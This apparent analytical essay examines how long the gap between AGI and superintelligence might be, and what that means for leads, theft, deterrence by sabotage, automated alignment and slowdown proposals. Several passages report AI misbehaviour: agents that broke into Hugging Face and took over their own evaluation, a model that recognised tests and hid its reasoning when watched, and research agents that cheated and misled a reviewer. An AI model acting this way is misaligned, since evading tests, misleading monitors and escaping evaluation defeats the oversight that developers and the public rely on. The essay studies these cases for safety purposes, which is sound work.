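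The third view is that no single step decides the balance of power. If a slightly worse version of AGI comes first and brings nearly as much military power, as Christiano argued in 2018, the leader's rivals will already have strong AI when AGI arrives. Davidson doesn't go that far, but he calls the period before human-level AI the "bigger crux" in the debate about takeoff. A country that used pre-AGI systems well could be ahead in money, chips and weapons before anybody had AGI.

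Some evidence already suggests that weaker AI matters. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

The third view is less plausible if progress is very fast, because weaker systems can't do much to change the world when each is the best available for only a few months. Christiano's recent forecasts of very fast progress therefore make his older argument less reassuring.

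### Comparing the lead with the interval

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of a follower, and both take the same time to get from AGI to superintelligence. The table counts months from the day the leader reaches AGI.

| | 3-month interval | 12-month interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches superintelligence | Month 3 | Month 12 |
| Follower reaches AGI | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Follower reaches superintelligence | Month 7 | Month 16 |
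| Follower's time with AGI before the leader has superintelligence | None | 8 months |
| Leader's time as the only owner of superintelligence | 4 months | 4 months |

The fourth row is the interval minus the lead. If the lead is longer than the interval, the leader finishes the second step before the follower finishes the first.

The last row is the same in both columns, so a short interval doesn't give the leader more time as the only one with superintelligence. But it does leave the follower less prepared when that time begins. With a three-month interval, people are still doing most of the follower's research when its rival reaches superintelligence. With a twelve-month interval, the follower has had eight months to automate its research, strengthen its computer security, and negotiate or prepare an attack. The first step therefore decides the balance of power if the interval is short,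 while with a longer interval the follower can still change the outcome after AGI.

A lead can also stay the same in months while growing in capability:

lead in months of old progress = lead in calendar months × pace compared with the old pace

| Pace of progress | What a four-month lead is worth | Leader's advantage in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 4 months of old progress | 2.2 times |
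| Twice the old pace | 8 months | 4.6 times |
| Ten times the old pace | 40 months | About 2,200 times |

The last column treats a year of progress at the old pace as a tenfold increase in effective compute, as Davidson and Houlden do. If METR is right that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, the middle row may already describe a four-month lead for Anthropic. The bottom row applies only after the leader has kept up the tenfold pace for all four months.

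The length of the lead also affects how carefully the leader can proceed. Aschenbrenner thinks a developer might need to delay by six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. A developer with a two-year lead could do this and still be eighteen months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind unless its rival also waited.

### How fast followers catch up

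The four months in the example come from Epoch AI's estimate of how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026. That is slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI's method favors the followers because it treats an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag grows to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

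The true gap may be even larger. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. It also notes that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. The gap also varies by skill. In autumn 2026, Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in hacking and other cyber skills, and about seven months behind at reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

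Release dates can make followers look faster than they are. Fast Company Middle East reports that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5, an "Opus-like" model, within a week of Anthropic's Opus. But GLM-5 scores 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 155.3 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Earlier lags varied a lot. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a capable open reasoning model, came only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, though it didn't fully catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* finds that DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

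The gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States, because many of the best open models are Chinese. The gap between the leading American companies is much smaller. Just before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored 157.7, 156.6 and 156.2 on Epoch AI's index, differences smaller than the margins of error. If the lead is only a few weeks, even a three-month interval would give the second company time to reach AGI before the first reached superintelligence.

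Using any of these lags to predict what will happen after AGI also poses a problem. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* distinguishes backward-looking from forward-looking gaps. Epoch AI measures the backward-looking gap, which is how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. The worked example needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. The two are equal only if the follower stays the same length of time behind.

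Followers may not catch up, because some of the ways they do so depend on the leader selling its models. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that kept its AGI secret would give its rivals no outputs to copy. Even when distillation works, according to Gradient Flow, relying on it too much limits how capable a follower's models can become, and a shortage of chips slows followers down because they can run fewer experiments.

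The shortage of chips could matter even more after AGI, when the number of automated researchers depends on the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as Z.ai and another Chinese company, Minimax, combined. Suppose the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips and the pace of automated research is proportional to the square root of the number of chips. The follower's interval is then about 3.2 times as long as the leader's (√10 ≈ 3.2). Its lag at the second step is:

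lag at superintelligence = lag at AGI + follower's interval − leader's interval

If the leader's interval is three months, the follower reaches superintelligence ten and a half months after the leader, and if it is twelve months, the follower is thirty months behind. Under these assumptions, a longer interval gives the follower more time with AGI before the leader has superintelligence, but it also gives the leader much more time as the only one with superintelligence.

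### Theft

A follower can skip most of this by stealing the leader's model. A trained model is a file of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies them can run the model on any suitable chips. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that security at the leading American companies was so poor that China could easily steal their secrets, and eventually the weights of AGI. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, and might finish first if it was less cautious.

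In the example with a three-month interval, suppose the follower steals the model after one month. If it has as many chips as the leader, it reaches superintelligence in month 4, and the leader's advantage shrinks from four months to one. If the leader spends half of its three months on safety tests and the follower skips them, the follower reaches superintelligence in the middle of month 3, two weeks before the leader.

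With a tenth of the chips, theft helps much less. The follower then reaches superintelligence nine and a half months after the theft and seven and a half months after the leader. Stolen weights are therefore most dangerous when held by a country that already has plenty of chips. Aschenbrenner expected China to get plenty of chips, because it could already make ones only two or three times worse for their price than Nvidia's and could build power stations much faster than the United States.

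A thief might not need the weights. Aschenbrenner writes that the important ideas behind a model could fit into an hour's phone call. He points out that Chinese companies have already trained large models, in answer to people who say that training one also takes practical know-how that nobody can write down. He seems right, and the companies' progress since then supports him. An idea that cuts the cost of research is also harder to guard than a file, because hundreds of employees have to know it.

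Theft weakens the argument that the first step decides the balance of power. Reaching AGI first decides little if a rival can steal it a month later.

### From superintelligence to military power

Even a leader who reaches superintelligence alone has to turn it into a means of winning a war. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of success. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a country defeat its rivals in most conflicts but leave their nuclear weapons working. A "strategic monopoly" would overcome those weapons too. Only a strategic monopoly amounts to a decisive strategic advantage against a nuclear power.

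Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence would reach the higher level. Better sensors might find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Hendrycks and colleagues have similar worries about submarines and mobile launchers.

The Gulf War comparison can be used to estimate how long a lead this would take, using Cotra's measure of years of technological progress per calendar year. Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten years of progress per calendar year. At exactly ten, the leader would need a lead of two to three years to gain an advantage of 20 to 30 years, as in the Gulf War. A four-month lead would give an advantage of a little over three years, which is useful but far smaller. To gain a 20-year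 advantage from a four-month lead, the leader would need 60 years of progress per calendar year.

This fits his claim that a lead of one to three years would be decisive, but not his further suggestion that months might be enough. For that he relies on a different mechanism, in which the first superintelligent systems disable an enemy's forces by hacking before anyone has built new weapons. That is possible but much more speculative. Governments can keep their most important weapons off the internet, and a nuclear power that saw its command systems failing might decide to launch.

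Even a twenty-year lead in weapons design gives little military advantage until factories have built the weapons. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner allows that robots could cause a few years of delay, partly because someone has to build the first ones before they can build their own factories. If weapons take two years to build after superintelligence and the leader is four months ahead, the follower will have had superintelligence for twenty months by the time the leader's weapons are ready, and will have had time to copy some of them. The leader needs to be ahead by more than the time it takes to build the weapons, and a short interval between AGI and superintelligence doesn't help with that.

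The Americans didn't dominate the world with their atomic monopoly, partly because they were reluctant to use it. A superintelligent AI might find better strategies than the Americans did, but its owner would still have to be willing to follow them.

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that small groups have sometimes conquered large countries without godlike technology. His main example is Hernán Cortés, who conquered the Aztec empire of several million people with about 500 Spaniards. But Cortés had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed a large part of the population. His success is a reason to worry about a superintelligent AI, because it shows that cunning and alliances can make up for small numbers, but it isn't good evidence that a technological lead is enough by itself.

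### Deterrence by sabotage

All of these examples assume that rivals watch the leader pull ahead and do nothing. Aschenbrenner himself expects countries to be strongly tempted to strike first, because a country that thinks it is about to fall permanently behind has little to gain by waiting. He hopes a deal can prevent this. Once it is clear the United States will win, it would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

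Hendrycks and colleagues think China wouldn't wait for such an offer. From China's point of view, an American project to build superintelligence is dangerous whether the Americans lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control, which would let them dominate China. America would see a Chinese project the same way. So each country has a reason to sabotage the other's project and should expect sabotage if it tries to get far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

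They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

- spying on a company's messages, staff and buildings
- secretly damaging training runs, or making chips fail more often
- openly attacking data centres or their power plants by computer
- bombing the data centres or power plants
- attacking many data centres, or threatening things that have nothing to do with AI

They think that the lower rungs will usually be enough. Spies could get into most companies by exploiting an unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone, and large training runs go wrong so often that the victim might not recognise sabotage. Protecting a project is much harder. Putting a huge data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders and hackers could still damage it.

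They conclude that deterrence already exists by default, but governments should make it more stable. They want governments to explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, put data centres far from cities, and agree not to build fortified ones. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs chatbots.

The proposal partly combines the first two views of which step decides. Rivals fear superintelligence, but the time to stop it is when a country starts to automate AI research, so the length of the interval matters greatly to deterrence. Suppose a rival needs two months to discover that the automation has started, one month to decide what to do and one month to carry out an attack. It would finish a month too late if the interval were three months, and with eight months to spare if it were twelve. Preparing the attack in advance could save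 a month, but the rival would still have to discover that the automation had started.

Noticing may be difficult. Satellites can see a data centre but not what its chips are doing, and an intelligence explosion based on better software wouldn't need new buildings. Even METR, which had Anthropic's help, couldn't measure the company's speed-up at all precisely, and foreign spies would usually know less. But they wouldn't need such precision, because a tenfold speed-up would be much more obvious than a twofold one. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre and report only whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing secrets, though they admit this is speculative.

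This is less of a problem for nuclear deterrence, because a country threatens to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, which nobody could mistake for something else. Sabotage has to come before the harm, based on uncertain intelligence about a process that speeds up gradually. A government may be too late if it waits for proof, but acting sooner risks attacking a harmless project and starting a war. The escalation ladder helps, since a government can begin with something small and deniable. But deniable sabotage is a poor warning, because the victim may think it was an accident. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, which would help even if some attacks stayed secret.

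Sabotage may also fail to stop the project for long. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy a trained model if copies exist elsewhere, so once AGI exists, the attacker would have to keep finding and destroying the chips that run it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China built its bomb. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, slowed that programme without ending it. These cases suggest that governments often hesitate to attack and that covert attacks mostly cause delay. But the proposal aims for delay, since Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades.

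The leader's growing abilities could also break the deterrent. An AI that is good at finding weaknesses in other people's software can also find them in its owner's, so each month of progress might make sabotage harder. Rivals would then have a reason to attack before they lost the chance. An agreement not to fortify data centres wouldn't prevent this, because companies need good computer security anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want companies to protect their models from terrorists. They could reply that a company can keep terrorists out while remaining vulnerable to a major power, but nobody knows whether that would still be true of a company with AGI.

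## What can be done in the time between the steps

If superintelligence arrives years rather than months after AGI, people will have more time to study AGI-level systems, learn from their failures and pass laws. How much the extra time helps depends on which problems people need to solve before superintelligence, and on how much of the work they can safely give to AI.

### What a longer interval could buy

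The biggest gain would probably be in research on aligning AI with what people want. Once a system exists, researchers can run experiments to find flaws they could only guess at before. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if people spent it on alignment.

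Extra time helps much less if the experiments can't be trusted. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that, about half the time, GPT-6 Astra could recognise that it was being tested. When safety testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

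A longer interval also gives people time to become alarmed by small failures before large ones happen. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took over the computers running their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the incident followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

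The warning took effect slowly. The writer Jasmine Sun recalls in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that the hack still wasn't huge news in mid-August. Amodei cited it in September as one of his two reasons for slowing down, and he published an outline of possible laws on 30 November. That outline, from just one company, came more than four months after the accident. If the hack had happened on the day AGI arrived and the interval were three months, superintelligence would have arrived before the outline.

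Amodei had complained about this mismatch before in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

### Which problems can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that some problems besides alignment are worth working on before superintelligence, while others can be left for an aligned superintelligence to solve. It partly disagrees with people who think alignment is the only problem worth working on in that period. They reason that a misaligned superintelligence would take over and nothing else would matter, while an aligned one could solve the other problems for us.

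If AI will soon find drugs much faster than people can, for example, years of searching by hand now won't make much difference. Some researchers also see limited value in preparing for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes people's preferences, because both will probably come late.

Other problems will arrive before AI can deal with them. AI might damage public debate before it is good at helping governments protect it. A small group might also use AGI, or something weaker, to seize control of a country or an AI company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI acting alone, because it would be easier for AI to help people who already have some power. Nobody else could then use superintelligence to undo the coup, because the people who carried it out would control it.

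A longer interval gives would-be dictators more time to use AGI, but it also gives courts, parliaments and employees more time to notice and stop them.

Some problems that arise late can also only be solved early. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and these could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant one has lasted nearly 60 years. New treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence wouldn't necessarily speed this up. Political leaders also serve for years, so before AGI exists, voters may already have chosen the people who will control superintelligence.

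The most interesting case is an agreement to share power. While the United States and China both think they might lose the race, each has a reason to promise the other a share of the benefits. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. If the value of a share rises with its square root, for instance:

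value of a guaranteed 20% = √0.2 ≈ 0.45

value of a 20% chance of everything = 0.2 × √1 = 0.2

Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's deal, in which the United States makes its offer after it is clear that it will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument suggests making the deal much earlier. But an early promise only helps if the winner has to keep it, and nobody has explained how a loser would enforce a promise against a country with superintelligence.

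People could also make AI useful sooner for urgent problems. Purchasing rules or worries about private data may keep officials from using the best AI at a crucial moment. Resolving these obstacles in advance might let officials use it a few months sooner, which could matter a great deal if the whole interval is only a year.

### Whether AGI can make superintelligence safe

AI companies hope to use AI for much of the alignment work. Each generation would help to align a slightly more capable one, until people had a superintelligence they could trust.

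The best evidence for this idea comes from an Anthropic study of August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models:

- deception
- agreeing with a user's false beliefs
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- following instructions hidden in data
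- seeking power
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- "reward hacking", or exploiting a flawed measure of success
- hiding uncertainty

For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote a short paper on it. An AI monitor then checked the code and rejected any method that copied a stronger model or used the test questions. If the code passed, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and all five agents could see the score before trying again.

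The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour the training had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

Each behaviour had three to five tests, which the researchers combined with a geometric mean. If a method closed 50%, 40% and 5% of the gap on three tests, it scored about 22%, compared with an ordinary average of 32%. A method that closed none of the gap on one test scored zero, so an agent couldn't do well by exploiting a single test.

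For all ten behaviours, the leading method also worked on a test the agents hadn't seen. The methods the researchers selected for further checks also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But when agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others, so the approach depends on someone first building several good tests.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers. The researchers had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results.

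The comparison was unfair to the humans, as the researchers acknowledge. People submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so the same money pays for many more attempts by agents.

In the experiment closest to the real problem, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated check of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The result is impressive, but the gap in capability between the two models was small, and the check covered only the same ten behaviours.

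Researchers already knew how to measure all ten faults. An AI that behaved well until it had a chance to seize power might pass all of these tests. Chen and colleagues add that some faults may appear only after days of work, so nobody could test hundreds of fixes for them in half-hour runs. They worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. They also didn't test whether the fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In *AI #194*, thezvi reports that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks, which hints that skill at other work doesn't guarantee skill at safety research.

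*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways the plan could fail. A misaligned AI might sabotage the research. People and AI might fail to find a solution, though they would know it. Or the research might contain serious errors that neither people nor AI noticed, leaving everybody wrongly confident that the next system was safe. The paper concentrates on the undetected errors, because alignment research includes many vague tasks whose results are hard to check.

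Such errors could accumulate as each system helped to train the next. If each of twelve handovers had a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all of them went well would be about 54% (0.95^12). Later systems might catch earlier mistakes, which would improve the odds, but a system trained by a flawed one might miss the same mistakes.

Anthropic's agents were not entirely trustworthy either, as 39 of their 1,601 methods involved cheating. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The monitor caught all 39, but its results can't show how many others it missed, and these agents weren't trying especially hard to avoid detection.

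People could check the work themselves, but at two hours for each of the 1,601 methods, one person would need about a year and a half of full-time work. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano expects large parts of AI development to soon become "extremely hard" for people to follow, so people would have to rely on AI to check other AI. Reed (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, expects a crucial "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. Methods that worked on weaker systems might then stop working.

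AGI seems likely to fix many of the faults that people can measure, but it is much less certain to fix the others. This is also why calendar time matters even if AI does nearly all the research. In three months, a hundred human reviewers have about 52,000 working hours between them, whether they are checking the work of a thousand AI researchers or a billion.

### Whether reaching AGI sooner gives people more time

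In February 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* that the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. He thought an early AGI would make coordination easier and would probably lead to a slower takeoff, because there would be less of a compute overhang. A slower takeoff would give people more time to learn from real systems how to make AI safe, and give society more time to adapt.

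The argument depends on companies continuing to accumulate chips whether or not anybody builds AGI. In the earlier invented example, superintelligence comes two years after AGI, and research speeds up with the square root of the number of chips. Delaying AGI by three years in that example gives people 36 more months before AGI but may shorten the interval after it.

| Growth in chips during the delay | Interval after AGI | Interval lost | Months gained before AGI for each month of interval lost |
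|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 8.5 months | 15.5 months | 2.3 |
| 2 times | 17 months | 7 months | 5.1 |
| None | 24 months | None | – |

If chips double every year, as in the top row, reaching AGI early makes sense only if a month with AGI is worth more than 2.3 months without it. That could well be true, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. In the middle row, a month with AGI would have to be worth more than five months without it, which would be hard to achieve if research can go no faster than people can check the AGI's work.

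The usual reply to Altman is that early progress also increases the number of chips. When a company releases an impressive model, it attracts customers and investors, and much of their money goes into data centres. ChatGPT had this effect after OpenAI released it in late 2022. Racing ahead can therefore bring AGI closer without reducing the number of chips available when it arrives. In 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was seeking trillions of dollars to expand chip production, which is hard to reconcile with wanting a smaller overhang.

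The reply seems stronger than the original argument, since companies have bought chips largely because AI kept improving. But the overhang still matters when designing a pause. If companies stopped improving their methods for a year while the number of chips doubled, the later interval would be about 30% shorter under the same assumptions. Limiting chips as well would avoid this.

### Proposals for slowing down

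Several people have proposed deliberately lengthening the time before superintelligence. At the end of July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 of them have signed it, according to Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (2026). Amodei followed with an essay in September and a sequel in November, and Christiano called for a pause that month. The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2040* as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

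An open letter can't make a company slow down or let anyone check whether it has. But its signatories have some power over their employers, because companies compete fiercely for good researchers. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over the race to build AI that might escape control. The other three proposals are more specific.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who must act | How others would check |
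|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Each new model that advances the frontier | AI companies and Congress, then other governments | Independent tests and evaluators working inside companies |
| *AI 2040* | A decision by the American president in 2028 or 2029 | American and Chinese governments | A verified agreement and full transparency about research |
| Christiano | The risk now, until security, alignment and governance are ready | AI companies, with governments coordinating | Transparency and shared safety standards |

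Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists five elements Amodei wants in a law, though he doesn't want to stop the training of new models. Companies would have to assess the risks before training advanced models or using them internally, and meet safety thresholds before going further. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. A new model might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor.

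The waiting period would directly lengthen the interval. Suppose that AI needs twelve generations to cross Aschenbrenner's gap and that each takes a month to build, or a year in total. A 60-day wait after each generation would extend this to about three years, and a 90-day wait to about four. Anthropic already makes its new models wait 14 days before they do any work on future models other than safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A wait of that length would extend the year to about 17 months. The actual delays would be shorter, because older models could continue the research during the wait and companies could make each generation a bigger step.

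The rule also requires a way to tell which models advance the frontier. In ChinaTalk's discussion, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause". In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI measures it on base models, before the later training that teaches them to do most useful work, so a company could improve its AI greatly without much change in the base model's perplexity.

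Embedded evaluators might notice such improvements if they saw enough. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes them but thinks companies haven't given them the full access they promised, because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. He also suspects an unwilling company could easily manipulate compulsory risk reports. In its study of Anthropic, METR saw a great deal inside the company but couldn't publish most of its best evidence.

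*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, suggests that companies instead pause when a model fails tests for dangerous abilities. This would avoid slowing harmless models, but it depends on tests that a capable model can't recognise as tests.

In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The main principles are to buy time and make research completely transparent, as Kokotajlo explains in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). People would hardly notice the slowdown, since world output would still grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year.

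A reader of the announcement objected that the plan assumes political leaders will accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028, and thought that a government convinced of the danger might simply take over the AI companies. After METR's study, the AI Futures Project's forecasters said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, so an agreement that waits for a presidential decision in 2028 or 2029 could come too late. According to thezvi, they now want companies to pause or greatly slow development first, ideally with an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

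thezvi reports that Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to frontier algorithms now, until their security and alignment methods are ready. Christiano argues that a later pause may be impossible, even though there would then be more capable systems to study. If a company builds an extremely powerful system and delays using it, somebody may steal the system or the methods behind it, and the company will no longer be able to wait safely. He would therefore slow down while the models are less dangerous and use the time to make a later pause possible.

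This is a good argument for improving security before AGI, whatever one thinks of a pause. Its weakness is that a pause on algorithms would be very hard to verify, because a new method can start as one person's idea.

Others want to ban superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to outlaw it permanently. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk drawing on work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development and ban large training runs. Countries that broke the treaty could face sanctions or the destruction of their infrastructure. Common Dreams quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely.

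### The objection from competition

While a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI's safety framework allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. So companies may not slow down even if they all want to.

Anthropic has tested how much it can do alone by delaying the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and pausing the general release of new frontier models. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Meanwhile, Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

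By those figures, two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead over China if nobody else waited. An American law would solve the problem between American companies but not with China. Amodei would try to preserve the American lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by protecting models from theft. thezvi thinks the lead is large enough for the United States to take reasonable precautions anyway.

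A law could also help the companies it is supposed to restrain. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that only large companies can afford the lawyers needed to comply, and that Amodei has no plan for making sure the officials in charge behave well.

The biggest obstacle is political. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support for Amodei's September essay. But President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

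Trump's refusal is the biggest problem for *AI 2040*, whose plan can't start without an American president's agreement, though in that scenario the decision might fall to his successor. It also means that no law backs Amodei's waiting period. Companies could still agree on a short pause, but Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Until that changes, companies can probably manage delays of weeks or a few months, well short of the extra year or two he wants.
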